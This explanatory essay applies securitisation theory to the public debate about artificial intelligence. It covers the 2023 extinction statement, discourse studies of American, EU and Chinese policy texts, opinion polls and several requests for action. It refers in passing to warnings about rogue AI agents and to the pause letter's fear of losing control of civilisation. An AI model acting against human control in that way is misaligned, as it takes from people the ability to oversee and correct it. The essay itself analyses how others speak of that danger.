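# Securitisation theory and the public debate about artificial intelligence: who gets to speak

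## What securitisation theory says

Securitisation theory is an account from international relations of how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies breaking the normal rules of politics. Ole Wæver, a researcher at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, sketched it in a 1989 working paper and developed it over the next decade with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, a group other scholars call the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since applied the theory to migration, HIV/AIDS, organised crime, climate change and cyber security. It is also useful for understanding the public debate about artificial intelligence, because some participants name a danger to a nation or to all of humanity and ask for measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

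### Why the word "security" needed a theory

For most of the Cold War, security scholars studied armies. Stephen Walt, who wanted to keep that focus, defined the field as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". From the 1980s, a growing number of scholars wanted to add pollution, poverty and migration. In *Security*, the book that gave the theory its full form, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) sided with these "wideners" against the "traditionalists", on the condition that security remained a particular type of politics and did not become a name for everything bad.

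In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that those who wanted to widen the concept of security shared two assumptions with the establishment they criticised: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. One widening proposal, by Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, defined security as the defence of four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver thought this a legitimate programme for world society but a poor concept of security, since any harm to any person would then count as a security issue. The word "security" was also associated with defence, enemies and the state, and activists who applied it to the environment brought in those associations too. After 1989, he observed, security establishments took up the new threats partly to stay relevant. He therefore asked what happens to an issue once somebody calls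 it a security issue.

Wæver's answer starts from the traditional meaning of security in relations between states. In that sense, a security problem threatens the state's existence as a sovereign unit. It takes priority over all other problems because the state cannot address them if it no longer exists, and this priority is the basis for claiming exceptional means. Wæver kept this logic but allowed the subject matter to vary. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which the 1998 book traced it: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

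### Saying as doing

The mechanism comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences, which philosophers call speech acts, perform an action rather than describe anything. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, gives two of his examples, the "I do" of a wedding and the line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can work or fail depending on who speaks and in what circumstances.

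Wæver treats saying "security" as an act. A state representative who says it "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the development in question. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that the analyst therefore studies the effects of declaring a threat rather than whether the threat is real.

Wæver had Eastern Europe in mind. The communist governments there tied public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat a demand for reform as a threat to the state at any moment. Anyone who wanted change had to keep their demands below the point at which the rulers would invoke security. In 1989 invoking security stopped working. The regimes had long lacked legitimacy, but they now lost support within their own elites as well, and when the final crisis came nobody wanted to take the lead and call the others to order.

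Invoking survival is risky because the attempt can fail, and Wæver compared it to raising a bet, since the speaker stakes general authority on a single issue. He noted that small states, aware of this risk, often avoid calling an infringement a security problem when they can do nothing about it, as Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

### The parts of a securitisation

The months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate the theory's few terms. The securitising actor is the person or body that makes the claim, here President George W. Bush. The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, here the United States. The existential threat is what the actor presents as a danger to that object's survival, here Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, here including the American public. Extraordinary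 measures, here the invasion, are actions that would normally break political or legal rules and that the actor defends as necessary for survival.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde counted bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups as possible actors, alongside heads of government. The referent object can be a state, but it can also be a nation or a religious community that fears for its identity. When it is larger than any state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation. Who gets to speak is less clear for a society than for a state, because a society has no offices whose holders may speak for it. In Wæver's phrase, it "is only there to be spoken for". Anyone can claim to do so, and how much legitimacy the speaker had becomes clear only in hindsight. Humanity is an even harder case. Wæver quotes the political theorist R. B. J. Walker, for whom the state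 is a political category in a way that humanity is not.

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale. Hansen and Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), quote its definitions. An issue is non-politicised when the state does not deal with it and nobody makes it a matter of public debate. It is politicised when it belongs to public policy and calls for government decisions and money. It is securitised when officials stop debating it as a political question and deal with it fast, in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum think the non-politicised end of this scale is empty as it stands, since the state regulates almost everything in some way. They would keep the term for issues that attract little political or media attention and that officials settle by consensus and technical means. (They have a separate word,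 technification, for talk that presents an issue as one for technical experts alone.)

Securitising an issue takes two steps, which are often confused. The first is the securitising move, the claim that the issue is an existential threat. The issue is securitised only if the audience accepts that claim. Many moves fail, so a speech full of words like "survival" and "emergency" is evidence only of an attempt.

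Buzan and colleagues (1998) set a lower bar for acceptance than the phrase "extraordinary measures" suggests. The claim has to gain enough resonance to make emergency measures defensible, but nobody has to take them. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the passage that sets this standard and finds it rather vague. In practice, researchers look for firmer signs. Buzan and colleagues had treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as only an attempt at securitisation. A decade later, Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that cyber security had been successfully securitised, and they pointed to institutions: a presidential commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, a prominent place in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia in 2008. These are decent evidence that governments took the threat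 seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone broke a rule, since ordinary policy also produces commissions and strategies.

### Who can speak security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions", which make securitisation more likely to succeed but do not guarantee it. They concern the form of the claim, the speaker's social position and the features of the threat.

Securitisation theorists call the form of a security claim the "grammar of security". The speaker has to say that something valued faces destruction, that dealing with the threat must come before other business, and that time is short. For example, a minister speaks security by saying that a dam will destroy the country, but not by calling the dam wasteful.

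Position means authority in the eyes of the audience. Some people, such as a defence minister or the head of an intelligence service, hold posts that make them what the book calls "generally accepted voices of security". The book describes a field in which many actors compete but which is biased towards the state, because states have historically had the task of providing security. Wæver had been blunter in 1995, when he wrote that security is articulated only "in an institutional voice, by elites".

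The nature of the threat also matters, because some things are easier to present as dangerous than others. Stritzel objects that this condition lets objective reality back into a theory that had set it aside. Wæver later replied that he meant things people have historically associated with danger, so the condition concerns collective memory rather than physical facts.

Of the three conditions, the speaker's authority matters most here, and scholars disagree about it. Stritzel finds two theories under one name. In Wæver's early work, which draws on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, the speech act has a force of its own and can create the speaker's authority. In his joint work with Buzan, authority comes largely from a position the speaker already holds. If the act can create authority, an outsider may gain standing by raising an alarm, but if authority has to come first,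 the alarm has no effect until someone with a position repeats it.

Stritzel sides with those who stress the speaker's position, using the American campaign against organised crime in the 1950s and 1960s as his case. The main securitising actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked for a long time in the background, shaping a flow of information that it controlled better than anyone else. Its warnings also drew on images Hollywood had already supplied, such as the machine gun and the gangster suit. One case cannot settle the dispute, but this one shows that an analyst who read only famous speeches would miss a lot. Vuori defends the speech-act reading against this kind of criticism, arguing that one can take context seriously and still hold that the act itself changes the political situation.

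Some people never make a securitising move at all. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald faults the framework for focusing on the speech of dominant actors. Lene Hansen, in earlier work that Balzacq and colleagues discuss, used the example of honour killings to show that silencing can do more than words to keep women insecure. Stritzel adds that long-standing relations of power may stop some claims before anyone voices them. All of this is hard to detect with a theory built on speech, and a count of who said what about a threat will tend to overstate how open the discussion was.

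### A power plant and a missile

Suppose smoke from a power plant near a border kills ten people in the neighbouring country, and a missile fired from the same side kills five. Almost all governments would treat the missile as a matter of national security, but few would treat the smoke that way, even though it kills more people.

In his discussion of the environment, Wæver argues that environmental harm is generally unintended, whereas security grew up as a field concerned with contests between wills, in which one state tries to override the sovereignty of another. Nobody at the plant set out to kill anyone. The missile looks like such a contest, and the state it hits has to show that it can still defend itself. The facilitating conditions also make the missile easier to securitise. Missiles have long been associated with war, the head of government and the generals can speak about them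 with the authority of their office, and the language of survival and urgency is readily available. The smoke goes to the environment ministry, where officials, doctors and lawyers will argue over filters and compensation, so it counts as politicised on the 1998 scale.

Either classification could change without any change in the facts. The neighbouring government might declare the smoke an attack on the nation's existence, and if its public agreed, the plant would become a security matter at the same level of emissions. Wæver advised against treating pollution this way because it hands the problem to the central state, encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and draws their attention away from their own pollution. Buzan, whom he quotes, would rather make producers and consumers count environmental costs than give the state emergency powers. The missile could stop being a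 security matter if both governments accepted that it was a misfire, handed it to an inquiry and settled the damages. This would be a small example of desecuritisation, the return of an issue from emergency talk to ordinary debate.

### Revisions and a standing objection

In the original theory, the audience does little more than accept or reject the speaker's claim. Thierry Balzacq gave it a larger role. In a 2005 article, he described securitisation as an interaction whose result depends on the words used, the context, and the relative power of speaker and listeners. In his later definition, the speaker uses metaphors, images, stereotypes and emotions to prompt listeners to work out for themselves how vulnerable the referent object is. On this account, a speaker must start from what a particular audience already feels and believes in order to persuade it.

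It also means that there may be several audiences. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, so a claim that convinces scientists may not convince voters. They also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Paul Roe's study of Tony Blair's decision to join the invasion of Iraq found that Blair failed to win over public opinion but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. This is an improvement, though it does not tell a researcher how to measure acceptance. A change of policy is one possible measure, but policies change by degrees.

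The Paris School, which scholars associate above all with Didier Bigo, departs further from Copenhagen. Its members study the daily routine of police, border guards, intelligence analysts and other security professionals rather than dramatic speeches. Baele and Thomson give examples of these practices: border fences, databases that combine security records with other kinds of records, professional meetings and new specialist agencies. None of these requires a securitising move. A government can fingerprint migrants for years without announcing that migration threatens the nation, and citizens who see the fence may draw that conclusion themselves. The people who run the systems hold the authority, and no public audience has to consent. Balzacq and colleagues place the Paris School alongside securitisation theory rather than inside it. Its interest in routine brings it close to riskification,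 in which officials manage the conditions that could lead to long-term harm, without an enemy or an emergency.

None of these writers asks first whether the threat is real. Wæver deliberately left that question out because he wanted to study what calling something a security threat does, and he held that a government can choose to handle even a serious problem without treating it as a security matter. The objection is that people who hear a warning have to ask whether it is true. Bush's claims about Iraqi weapons and a truthful warning of an imminent attack could have the same speaker, audience and grammar, and the theory offers no way to tell them apart. Someone who relied on it alone might come to hear every alarm, even a correct one, as a bid for power.

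## Threat, risk or ordinary policy: how AI is spoken of

Much of the public talk about AI falls between "politicised" and "securitised" on the 1998 scale. People warn of catastrophe but ask for ordinary regulatory measures such as testing, audits and reporting rules. Scholars of climate politics faced the same difficulty earlier and began to treat talk of risk as a distinct way of speaking. Researchers on AI have borrowed this approach.

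### Three ways of speaking

By the early 2010s, several writers on security argued that risk had become the new security. They said governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at merely potential dangers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) disagreed, arguing that people who speak of risks follow different rules from people who speak of threats. Corry called turning an issue into a question of risk "riskification".

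A threat, in this account, is a direct cause of harm, such as an army on the border. A risk is a set of conditions that makes harm possible, such as a town on a flood plain with old dykes and no warning system. The town can't remove the flood plain, so it has to keep strengthening its dykes and watching the river. Corry calls this "second-order" security because it deals with the conditions behind the harm, and it leads to long-term precaution rather than emergency action.

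Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, built a framework on this distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted that framework for AI. The framework separates the three ways of speaking by their grammar, the action they call for and what they justify.

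| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued object and endangers its existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | The object is something people can measure, adapt and govern |
| Action demanded | Defend the object against an outside danger | Improve governance and make the object more resilient | Get the most benefit by weighing this goal against others |
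| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy, in the name of survival | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

Three speakers might agree on how likely an AI model is to help someone make a dangerous virus, yet speak of that possibility in different ways. A speaker who treats it as a threat might say that terrorists are about to use such models to kill millions, so the state must seize the models now and keep its methods secret. A speaker who treats it as a risk would point to the combination of capable models, cheap DNA synthesis and weak screening of orders, and ask for tests before release, with a safety margin in case the tests miss something. A speaker who treats it as ordinary policy would say that screening takes laboratories' time and money, and that the legislature should decide how much screening is worthwhile.

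Researchers who classify documents look at the words used, who is supposed to act, and with what tools. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) gives "survival", "urgent" and "destruction" as examples of threat language, and "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" as examples of risk language. It associates military and police officials with threat language, and risk scientists and insurance companies with risk language. But words alone can mislead. Rhinard and colleagues, for example, found a risk-oriented approach to security under the label "business as usual" in the three countries they studied.

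Scholars disagree about whether riskification is a kind of securitisation. Corry says it is not. Later writers mostly place it on a continuum, and Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, put it between normal policymaking and full securitisation. Nearly every government orders risk assessments for AI, so on the continuum nearly every government would count as securitising it a little. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, accept the continuum but warn that without clear criteria researchers could count any new practice as securitisation. Corry's separation is safer for studying AI, because it keeps the word "securitisation" for claims that a threat to survival justifies setting aside normal rules.

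Riskification is calmer than securitisation but not necessarily more democratic. Barquet and colleagues studied how four cities (Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen) prepare for floods and storms, and found that in each, the language of risk depoliticised the subject and drew attention away from its wider effects on society. Experts handle such issues with models and measurements, often out of public view. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent. A shift from threat to risk may therefore move authority from generals to technical specialists without giving the public more say.

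### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about AI and human extinction. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed.

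The statement opens with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". The word "extinction" is the language of threat, since it puts survival at stake, but the words around it are the language of risk. To mitigate a danger is to reduce it, whereas a country under attack expects its army to stop the attacker, and "risk" implies something that may never happen. The phrase "from AI" could fit either, because it leaves open whether the danger comes from a machine acting on its own, a terrorist who uses one, or companies that release systems too early. In Corry's terms, AI is a threat if it directly causes the harm and a risk if "AI" is shorthand for a set of dangerous conditions.

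The signatories then say that this "should be a global priority". In Wæver's theory, a security problem comes before all others, but the signatories ask only for "a" priority and set no deadline. "Global" suggests that the referent object is humanity, although the sentence does not contain the word "humanity".

The last clause places the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Governments have responded to the danger of nuclear war by keeping secrets, taking emergency powers and naming an enemy, but also by negotiating arms control for decades. Pandemics are mostly a matter for health ministries and disease monitoring until one breaks out and governments take emergency measures such as closing schools. Each comparison therefore supports treating AI either as an emergency or as a matter of ordinary policy, and the signatories call both pandemics and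 nuclear war "risks".

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the sentence as threat talk on behalf of humanity. They argue that it presents AI as an existential threat, calls for urgent action, goes beyond conventional risk management and puts AI next to dangers that have justified exceptional measures before. The first and last reasons are fair. The claim about urgency is weaker, because the phrase "important and urgent risks from AI" is in the preamble and the sentence itself has no word for urgency. The claim about going beyond risk management is also weaker, because the sentence asks for no particular measure.

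The difference between threat talk and risk talk can be small. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify as risk talk all three statements issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. Yet the Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which is at least as alarming as the one-sentence statement of 2023. They also proposed remedies, namely technical research and a "prudent international governance regime". The main difference seems to be that the signatories of the one-sentence statement proposed no remedies.

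The organisers' own comments support both readings too. In the press release Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the one before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists discussed what was coming. He also said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions", which is plainly risk talk. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". In their online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Trying to bring an issue into debate is politicisation rather than securitisation, which in the Copenhagen account takes an issue out of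 debate.

People can use a sentence in ways its writers did not intend. This one proposes no remedy, so an official who thinks in terms of enemies can call for emergency controls, and a regulator can call for licences and inspections. The lack of a remedy probably also made it easier for company heads and academics to sign the same list.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked at the statement as part of a larger study of how people in the United States talk about AI as a security matter. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language shapes social reality, on 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the news outlets CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with thirty codes, which they took from securitisation theory and extended after a first reading.

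"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarisation" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" 255.

"Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. The ratio of "risk" to "threat" in these pairings is more than nine to one, although "risk" is only about three times as common as "threat" in the texts overall. "Militarisation" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", which appeared mostly near "control". In these texts, the people who write about catastrophe therefore seem to be taking part in a different debate from those who write about armed rivals.

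Two government documents show the contrast best. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the November 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Militarisation" made up 10.67% of the report's codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, "militarisation" made up 1.60% of the codings, "regulation" 20.32% and "risk" 42.24%.

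Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions. A security commission's job is to look for adversaries, while the White House has a whole economy to regulate. They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They rightly call the evidence for this inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership includes a plan to protect the American advantage, but his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI reads more like risk management.

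Comparing two documents cannot separate these explanations. The commission's report and Biden's order differ in institution, president, year and type of document, and ChatGPT appeared between them. An executive order that sets rules will say a lot about regulation whatever its writers fear. Similarly, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report titled "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" will say a lot about military matters whatever its writers fear. "Militarisation" reached 43.7% in that report, the highest figure that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give for that code.

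Biden's order also shows how hard it is to separate risk from ordinary policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it a risk-based form of securitisation because it singles AI out from other risks and names national security as something to protect. Later in the article, they write that one of its main requirements, that developers of very large models report on their training and test results, fits easily within normal politics and resembles standard practice in the drug and aviation industries. The second judgement is more convincing. The order mentions dangers to national security, but a reporting duty does not release anyone from the rules, so in Corry's terms the order was riskification at most.

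Two of the 25 texts contained no security grammar. One was a 2024 State Department text about a speech on AI and sustainable development. It named no enemy, no future danger and nothing in need of protection.

The technical and scientific texts differed from the government ones in their referent object, the thing to be protected, which for most of them was humanity. The three statements from the International Dialogues are full of words like "humanity", "global" and "international". But in a 2024 essay the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke for the "free world" against China, and the conservative policy agenda Project 2025 also treated AI as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party. The general finding is plausible, but three of the main texts behind it come from a single series of meetings and a fourth is one sentence long.

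A larger problem is how Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose their texts. They searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They took care to include texts that disagreed with one another, but their search would have missed a government paper on AI and copyright, or on AI in schools. A high count for "security" is to be expected in such a collection. The contrast between the commission and the order is decent evidence of how people speak when they discuss AI as a danger, but the collection cannot be used to estimate how much of the whole debate sounds like this.

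Word counts are also a poor measure of whether an audience accepted the claim. A commission can use "adversary" on every page without persuading its readers. Counts don't distinguish a claim from its denial either. An article in the study, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued against calling AI an existential threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite it as another example of humanity being presented as the threatened object, although the sentence they quote is about regulations for the "real risks" of AI applications and does not mention humanity.

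*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* (Jakaria, 2025) covers a wider range of sources, with 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025. Jakaria sorts them into three patterns: AI as an opportunity, as a risk and as something to control. All three were likely to appear, because Jakaria chose the documents to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views. The risk pattern is more informative. It consists mostly of biased algorithms, lost jobs, disinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons, while human extinction appears only in passing, as part of what the media say about AI. Legislatures already debate most of the harms in this pattern, and a researcher who starts from security documents will tend to miss them.

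### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The word "safety" appears in nearly all AI policy, which makes governments appear to agree. Guo and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* by mapping which words appear together in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. The texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

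They moved a window of fifteen words through each set of texts, one word at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words meet often by chance, so they corrected for frequency with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] ÷ [ −log₂ P(x, y) ]

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The result is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang linked terms with a high enough score, and kept some links for basic words such as "AI" and "safety" based on raw counts. They then looked at which terms had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected terms. They read the first as a sign of what a government thinks it is governing, and the second as a sign of how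 it governs.

| | Term with the most links | Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk | conformity assessment, notified body | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | risk | education, employment, finance | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *anquan* (safety or security) | generated content, labelling | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

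Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the name "AI". The EU treats AI as a product that must pass an inspection before sale, the United States as a system whose performance each sector has to manage, and China as a stream of content that could disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments lack a common object to coordinate on, even when they want to.

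The evidence for this is strongest for the EU, where "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety", and very thin for the United States. Because the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls into fifteen windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly fifteen. The claim that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore rests on what looks like one mention of each word. The link with "harm" is better supported, since "harm" appears in more than half of the American windows that contain "safety", but it points less clearly to engineering. The American material is also small, with 26 uses of "safety" against 154 in the EU texts and 196 uses of *anquan* in the Chinese ones.

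The rankings of central terms are closer than they appear in the table. The published scores are consistent with networks of fifty terms, in which American "risk" is linked to 19 of the other 49 and "right" to 18. "Safety" has 14 links in all three networks, and it ranks first in China only because the other Chinese terms have fewer. The Chinese word, *anquan*, also has an advantage because it covers both "safety" and "security".

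Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, and ask why the results differ so much. They did not test that assumption, since they did not look for claims about survival, an audience that accepted those claims, or measures outside the normal rules. Their results give some reason to doubt it. "Threat" is missing from all three of their lists of leading terms. Inspections, technical documents and sector-by-sector risk management are what one would expect from Corry's riskification, and the EU uses some of the same measures to regulate lifts and toys. The Chinese texts come closest to security in the older sense, because they connect *anquan* with stability.

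Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government was securitising AI, presenting it as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. In Zeng's account, old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's concern for its own security and great-power rivalry make this message easier to accept. The communist rulers in Wæver's example, by contrast, invoked security to stop people from demanding change. Zeng thought the method could backfire by turning Chinese AI policy inward and damaging the industry it was supposed to build.

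*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) reports that the chatbot's success worries the Chinese government, both as a sign that China is losing ground to the United States and as a danger to the ruling ideology. The government responded with rules on generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability, which is consistent with the words that appear alongside *anquan* in Guo and Zhang's texts.

But Zeng has also argued that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security does. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, describes this as a main claim of Zeng's book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, and finds strong the evidence that the policy has several motives. The two positions are compatible if Beijing uses the language of security partly to win support for a policy of growth. In that case, a provincial government or a company may go along with the policy for the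 money, and its cooperation would be poor evidence that it believes in the threat.

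## Whether audiences agreed and exceptional measures followed

Frequent talk about the dangers of AI does not show that anyone agreed to act on them. Securitising moves about AI have at least four audiences. The public can reward or punish politicians, legislators can create new powers, officials can use the powers they already have, and a company's board can stop work on a model without asking anyone.

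Each audience would show acceptance differently. Members of the public would have to support emergency measures knowing their drawbacks, or vote against politicians who refused to adopt them. Legislators would pass laws they would normally reject as intrusive. Officials would do things they had earlier ruled out. A board would give up income, for example by withholding a finished model while competitors kept selling theirs. Most polls measure only worry, which is not enough to show acceptance.

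### What the polls measure

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Only 38% were very concerned, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. The answers about action are more useful. 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a similar preference for slowing AI down without stopping it. Independent standards are ordinary regulation, which drug companies already face. Fewer than a third of adults chose a halt, the option closest to an exceptional measure.

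Results also depend heavily on the question. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would wipe out the human race, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite another YouGov poll, from July 2023, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Presumably many people thought the danger should be a global priority without being worried about it themselves. Respondents could agree that it was a priority without accepting any sacrifice, so the 70% cannot count as consent to emergency powers.

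By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44%. This matters for acceptance because the current administration depends mainly on conservative voters.

### Why extinction messages have not mobilised people

People can be concerned about AI and still do nothing, because other problems seem more pressing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low, even after the extinction statement and other well-publicised warnings.

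In October 2025 the team tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so a typical respondent saw every message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

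Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced the public. The researchers reply that many of its viewers remembered the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

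The message test did not examine these explanations, though they are plausible. It ranked the messages, and even the lowest-ranked message can persuade some people. Participants also did not have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the subject to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the winning theme may produce less action than its score suggests. The fieldwork also predated the events of 2026, including the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the Quinnipiac poll.

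The Harvard survey examined how hearing the argument at length affected people who were already interested. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public book event. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

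In the main question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a severe, irreversible loss of human power, assuming that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 61% did not change their answer. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

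Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title. The attendees' initial estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the survey's two authors. The most informative result is the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, which is too few to establish a trend.

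The condition about unimpeded companies also limits what the survey can show about acceptance. Respondents predicted what would happen if nobody intervened, and a person who answered 70% may think modest regulation would be enough. No question covered which measures the audience would support.

### Four requests for action

Polls cannot show whether anything followed, so it helps to put the same questions to four cases in which people asked for something definite.

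| Case | The request | On whose behalf | Who agreed | What followed | Break with normal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Humanity | Over 30,000 signatories | No leading company paused | None |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties for developers of the most expensive models | The public | Both houses of the legislature, but not the governor | A veto | None |
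| EU postponement, 2026 | More time before duties for high-risk AI apply | European companies | The European Parliament and member states | Delays of 12 to 16 months | None |
| US export controls, 2026 | Cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | The United States | The Commerce Department, with Trump's allies divided | Both models went offline, one partly returning before 1 July | Disputed |

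The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, is the clearest securitising move on behalf of humanity. It asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, demanded an immediate halt, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The later extinction statement contained no such demand. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed the pause letter, but the decision lay with the boards and executives of a few companies, and they carried on. Musk himself launched a new AI company the same year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not yet training GPT-5. This did not amount to compliance, which would have required OpenAI to stop something it would otherwise have done.

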